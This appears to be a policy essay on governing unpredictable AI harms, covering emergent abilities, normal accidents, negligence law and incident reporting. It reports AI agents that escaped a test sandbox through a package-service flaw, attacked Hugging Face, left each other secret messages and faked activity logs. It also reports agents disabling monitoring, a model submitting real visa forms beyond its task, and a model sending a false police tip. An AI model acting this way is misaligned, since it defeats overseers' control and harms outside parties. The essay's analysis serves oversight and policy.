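*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes tasks on which small models did little better than chance but models above a certain size did well. The smallest versions of GPT-3, for example, nearly always failed to add three-digit numbers, while the largest usually succeeded. If dangerous abilities appear the same way, tests on today's model will give no warning of them in the next one.

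Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has the same chance, p, of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the task is p^10. If p is 60%, the model completes 0.6% of the tasks. At 80% it completes 11%, and at 95% it completes 60%. Counting only completed tasks therefore makes steady improvement on each step look like a sudden jump.

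Regulators could use this by requiring developers to report success on the separate steps of a dangerous task. For a cyberattack, these might include finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving to another machine. Such reporting wouldn't remove the danger, because an attacker needs the whole attack to work, so harm can jump suddenly even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Testers also still have to know which steps to measure.

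A model can also become more dangerous without getting larger. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, and that retraining can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. Extra tools and software can add dangerous abilities, and so can letting a model do more computing for each answer, according to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026). The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations counts only training, so a model below it could end up as capable as one above it.

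The Centre for Future Generations concludes that governments should intervene earlier, by deciding which systems are too risky to develop at all. Such a ban avoids relying on tests that might miss something. But someone still has to judge in advance which systems are too risky, and the sceptics think nobody can make that judgement.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that combine two properties will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways the operators don't expect or can't see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture can wait until next week. A dam is tightly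 coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each problem was small, but together they destroyed the reactor's core.

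Extra safeguards can make a system less safe because they add parts that can fail. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, engineers added metal plates late in construction as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI applications often belong to opaque, connected systems in competitive settings, where an error can spread before anyone detects it. The Hugging Face attack fits this description. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the test machines had one indirect link to the internet, a service that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they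 reached one with internet access. They carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face within hours. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued that ordinary management failures explain even Three Mile Island, the accident that inspired the theory. Like the crash of TWA Flight 514, that accident followed a near miss. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a memo asking for clearer instructions, but the company didn't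 pass them on before the accident.

Perrow is still a good guide to which precautions to prefer. A regulator worried about normal accidents would make systems simpler and slower before adding more filters. It might limit how agents communicate, separate test networks from office networks, or require a pause before an agent does anything irreversible.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

Courts have long dealt with freak accidents. In negligence cases, they generally ask whether a careful person could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. They don't require anyone to have foreseen exactly how it would happen.

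In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where people were welding, and it caught fire. Ten years later the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, decided that the company operating the ship did not have to pay for the burnt wharf. The company could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but on the evidence in that case it could not have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

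*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) had the opposite outcome. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and the vapour exploded. One of the boys, aged eight, was severely burned. Nobody would have predicted the explosion, but a child burning himself on a lamp was an obvious danger, so the House of Lords allowed his claim.

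The owners of ships damaged in the Sydney fire also sued, and they won in 1966. On the evidence in their case, a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire. A small risk was enough because the fire could do great damage and stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

American courts use a similar test, which usually limits liability to harms of the sort that made the conduct careless. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has ruled on that claim. Under the reasoning in *Hughes*, Bonta would not need to show that anyone at OpenAI could have predicted the flaw in the package service or the message board. Drawing on the 1966 ruling, he could also argue that even if staff thought in June that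 an attack on outsiders was unlikely, pausing one evaluation would have been a small burden compared with the possible damage.

The same reasoning applies to the medicine assistant. Its developer can foresee that patients might take too much paracetamol, whether the cause is a foreign brand name, a cold remedy or a misread label. A duty to check the patient's total dose covers all of these causes without listing them.

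But the law has no fixed rule for how broad a "kind" of harm is. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a colleague. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but it won because the court treated the eruption, which came from a chemical reaction nobody had known about, as a different kind of accident. It is hard to see why an explosion counted as the same kind of accident as a burn from a lamp, while an eruption did not count as the same kind as a splash.

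Kinds of AI failure are easy to define too broadly. "A model may do something its developer did not intend" covers both a rude joke and a cyberattack, and a developer couldn't work out from it what to do about either. A description is specific enough if it leads to a precaution that an inspector could check. For example, "An agent with hacking skills may leave its test environment" leads directly to limits on network access, while "Retraining may change other behaviour" leads only to a general check afterwards.

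Judges also have an advantage over regulators because they decide how broadly to describe a harm after seeing the accident, while regulators have to decide beforehand. So although negligence law is good evidence that a duty of care can work without exact predictions, regulators need something more concrete to put in a rule.

### Precautions that need no exact prediction

Engineers protect people against events that they can't describe in detail. Bridge designers don't know which lorries will cross in 30 years, so they make the bridge stronger than the heaviest expected traffic requires. The medicine assistant could have a safety margin too, sending patients to a pharmacist once they had taken 3,000 milligrams of paracetamol in a day, although the maximum is 4,000. The margin would protect people who had forgotten taking a tablet, but it would inconvenience some whose next dose would have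 been safe.

For an agent, a safety margin means assuming that it is better at escaping than the tests suggest. In October 2026, the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued joint advice on agents in training and testing. The advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, tells developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A developer can plan for this without knowing which flaw an agent will find.

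Defence in depth uses several independent safeguards, so that one failure does not cause harm. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one attack in 100 uses a trick that defeats all three, perhaps because they run on the same language model, about one in 91 gets through.

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. This was sensible for the test, but it removed one layer of protection and made it more important to isolate the test machines. In October OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A monitor adds little protection against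 an agent that can switch it off. The three agencies advise developers to attack their own controls before using them, which partly answers Perrow's concern about faulty safeguards.

Releasing a system in stages limits the damage from failures nobody anticipated. Suppose an unforeseen fault makes the medicine assistant give one unsafe answer in 5,000, and the developer takes four days to notice. At a million conversations a day, patients would receive 800 unsafe answers. If only 1% of patients had access at first, they would receive eight, although the developer might then take longer to notice the pattern. Staged release works badly if the first failure could be catastrophic. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack happened during internal testing.

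Developers already have many of the tools they need to monitor models in use. Ansari assessed 20 measures for monitoring, checking and controlling AI models, and judged that major providers already used the basic technology for 15. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second assessor gave the same rating for five of a sample of seven. The ratings also assume that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari found no measure adequate against a state determined to evade it.

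Monitoring achieves little unless someone has the authority to stop the system and knows when to do so. The three agencies advise companies to decide in advance how to respond to particular situations, and to automate those responses. For instance, a company could set a rule that ends a test immediately if an agent reaches the open internet without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have had to judge in June whether the evaluation was worth continuing. The rule would stop some harmless tests, but interrupting a test usually does much less damage than interrupting a hospital system.

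Dean Ball applies the same idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, comparing AI rules to a constitution, which sets out how to settle disputes without deciding them in advance. Ball would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, partly because models change almost weekly and older thresholds failed to cover early reasoning models. A rule for companies would also apply to internal testing, but a company can have excellent procedures on paper and still ignore an alert.

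### Resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether prediction should be the goal. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think this will give society time to find problems and adapt.

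Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. They would fund better defences against cyberattacks, build up technical expertise in government, protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by controlling the model alone. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to a customer or a fraud victim, but email filters and web browsers can still catch the fraud. They think restricting powerful models to a few companies could even make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those companies' safeguards.

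Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to rules that depend on speculative forecasts, such as a ban on publishing a model because it might one day cause a catastrophe. Their argument is compatible with acting in advance, since incident reporting and stronger defences have to exist before an accident.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people were adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies and that AI could speed up its own development. Society might then have months to adapt instead of decades. Relying on resilience also works only if society can recover from the first serious failure, and it may not recover from an engineered pandemic.

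The Hugging Face attack gives each side some support. Hugging Face detected the intruder and shut it out on its own, days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. This is how resilience is supposed to work. But one of the models involved had not been released, so slow adoption could not have protected anyone from it. The case for resilience is strongest when society can survive the first failure and learn from it, but even then society needs a way to find out about failures inside companies.

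### Control incidents and near misses

Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because a near miss can reveal the same weakness as an accident without anyone getting hurt. AI companies need an agreed definition of an incident before they can do the same. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus as of July 2025 on what counts as an AI incident, and includes near misses in its own definition.

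NIST, NSA and CISA now define more specific terms for agents. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies class its actions as instructed, so the trick alone does not count as a control incident. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

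Under these definitions, agents that get onto the internet against the rules of their test have caused a control incident, even if they attack nobody. If staff found the open route before any agent used it, that would be a near miss.

A control incident can also happen without hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US government form. When the page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, so a database that counts only actual harm might leave the case out.

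The agencies list ten voluntary practices. The last three are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. In November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among the areas needing more work.

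The number of near-miss reports could be a serious problem. Suppose ten companies each run a million agent tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 produces a near miss. The government would receive 365,000 reports a year, more than the American aviation system handled in its first 20 years. A workable rule would require immediate reports of the most serious near misses and regular totals for the rest. The agencies already advise companies to set clear criteria and severity scores, but leave a common scale for future work.

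### Why California did not require a report

The binding rules are narrower than the federal advice:

| | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours |
| EU, for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |

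AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law on incident reporting for frontier models.

OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to California. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack caused none of these.

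The fourth kind is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, which KQED gives as one reason why the law didn't apply. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, and outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Someone could reasonably argue that OpenAI should have reported this. Companies usually choose the less demanding interpretation of an ambiguous law, and in this case the state's officials agreed with that interpretation.

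A spokesperson for the emergency office said the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, since the theft of a laptop gives the state no information about AI. But SB 53 is supposed to help lawmakers by producing evidence about AI risks, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. By that standard, the law's reporting threshold is in the wrong place, because it required no report on the year's most informative AI failure. The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a first step and says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

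State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Another weakness of California's deadline is that it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic did not detect this until late September and told the department in early October. Whether or not the law covered that tip, a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report an incident than one that notices it immediately.

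*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) avoids the need to list reportable harms in advance. It would require a developer to write a safety case about threats to national security before deploying a frontier system. Any event that weakened a claim in the safety case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. If the same approach covered internal tests, a developer that had claimed its test machines were isolated would have to file a report the first time an agent on them reached the internet. The scheme suits unpredictable failures well because the developer's own assumptions determine what it must report. However, developers would have an incentive to write vague safety cases, so someone would have to reject claims too vague to be proved wrong.

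### GovAI's seven recommendations

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack. But the EU doesn't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

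State authorities also had to ask for evidence after the attack. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material related to it, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

GovAI makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column applies each one to this case.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Regulators could have learned about weaknesses in the test environment before agents used them |
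| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI could not have treated the attack as exempt because it began in a test |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigators could have examined OpenAI's decisions in May and June |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face might have known whom to call on the first day |
| Specify which records developers must keep | The attorneys general would not have had to ask |
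| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less reason to fear reporting the first escapes |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Other developers could have looked for the same weaknesses |

The first two would do most to close the gap that California's officials described. Independent investigation would probably cost the most, because a government would need experts on frontier models who don't depend on the companies for work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends an independent investigation agency. It would combine mandatory and voluntary reports from companies with reports from the public. For failures like a wrong dose of medicine, patients and pharmacists may know about the harm long before the developer does.

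### Candid reports and lawsuits

The reports most useful for preventing the next accident are also the riskiest for the company that writes them. A candid report covers what went wrong, when staff found out and which safeguards were weak. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information.

In California's lawsuit, Bonta supports his claim that OpenAI endangered the public by citing the company's own statements about agents that disabled monitoring and its research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. If the case succeeds, other companies' lawyers may advise them to publish less. Bonta's strongest argument for using this evidence is that a company shouldn't escape responsibility for endangering people just because it described the danger accurately.

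IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, a safe harbour that would be combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Broad protection could let a developer escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it promptly. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them obtain the underlying logs and question the staff. US law already treats the NTSB's reports on air accidents in a similar way.

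California's SB 53 gives developers who report incidents less protection than NASA's aviation reporting system gives pilots. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so journalists and competitors can't request them. But the attorney general enforces SB 53, and the state's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other state agencies. An agency that can't fine developers, such as NIST, could collect the reports and remove the names, as NASA does for aviation. Removing names would protect developers less than it protects pilots, though, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and the details of an incident would often reveal which one was responsible.
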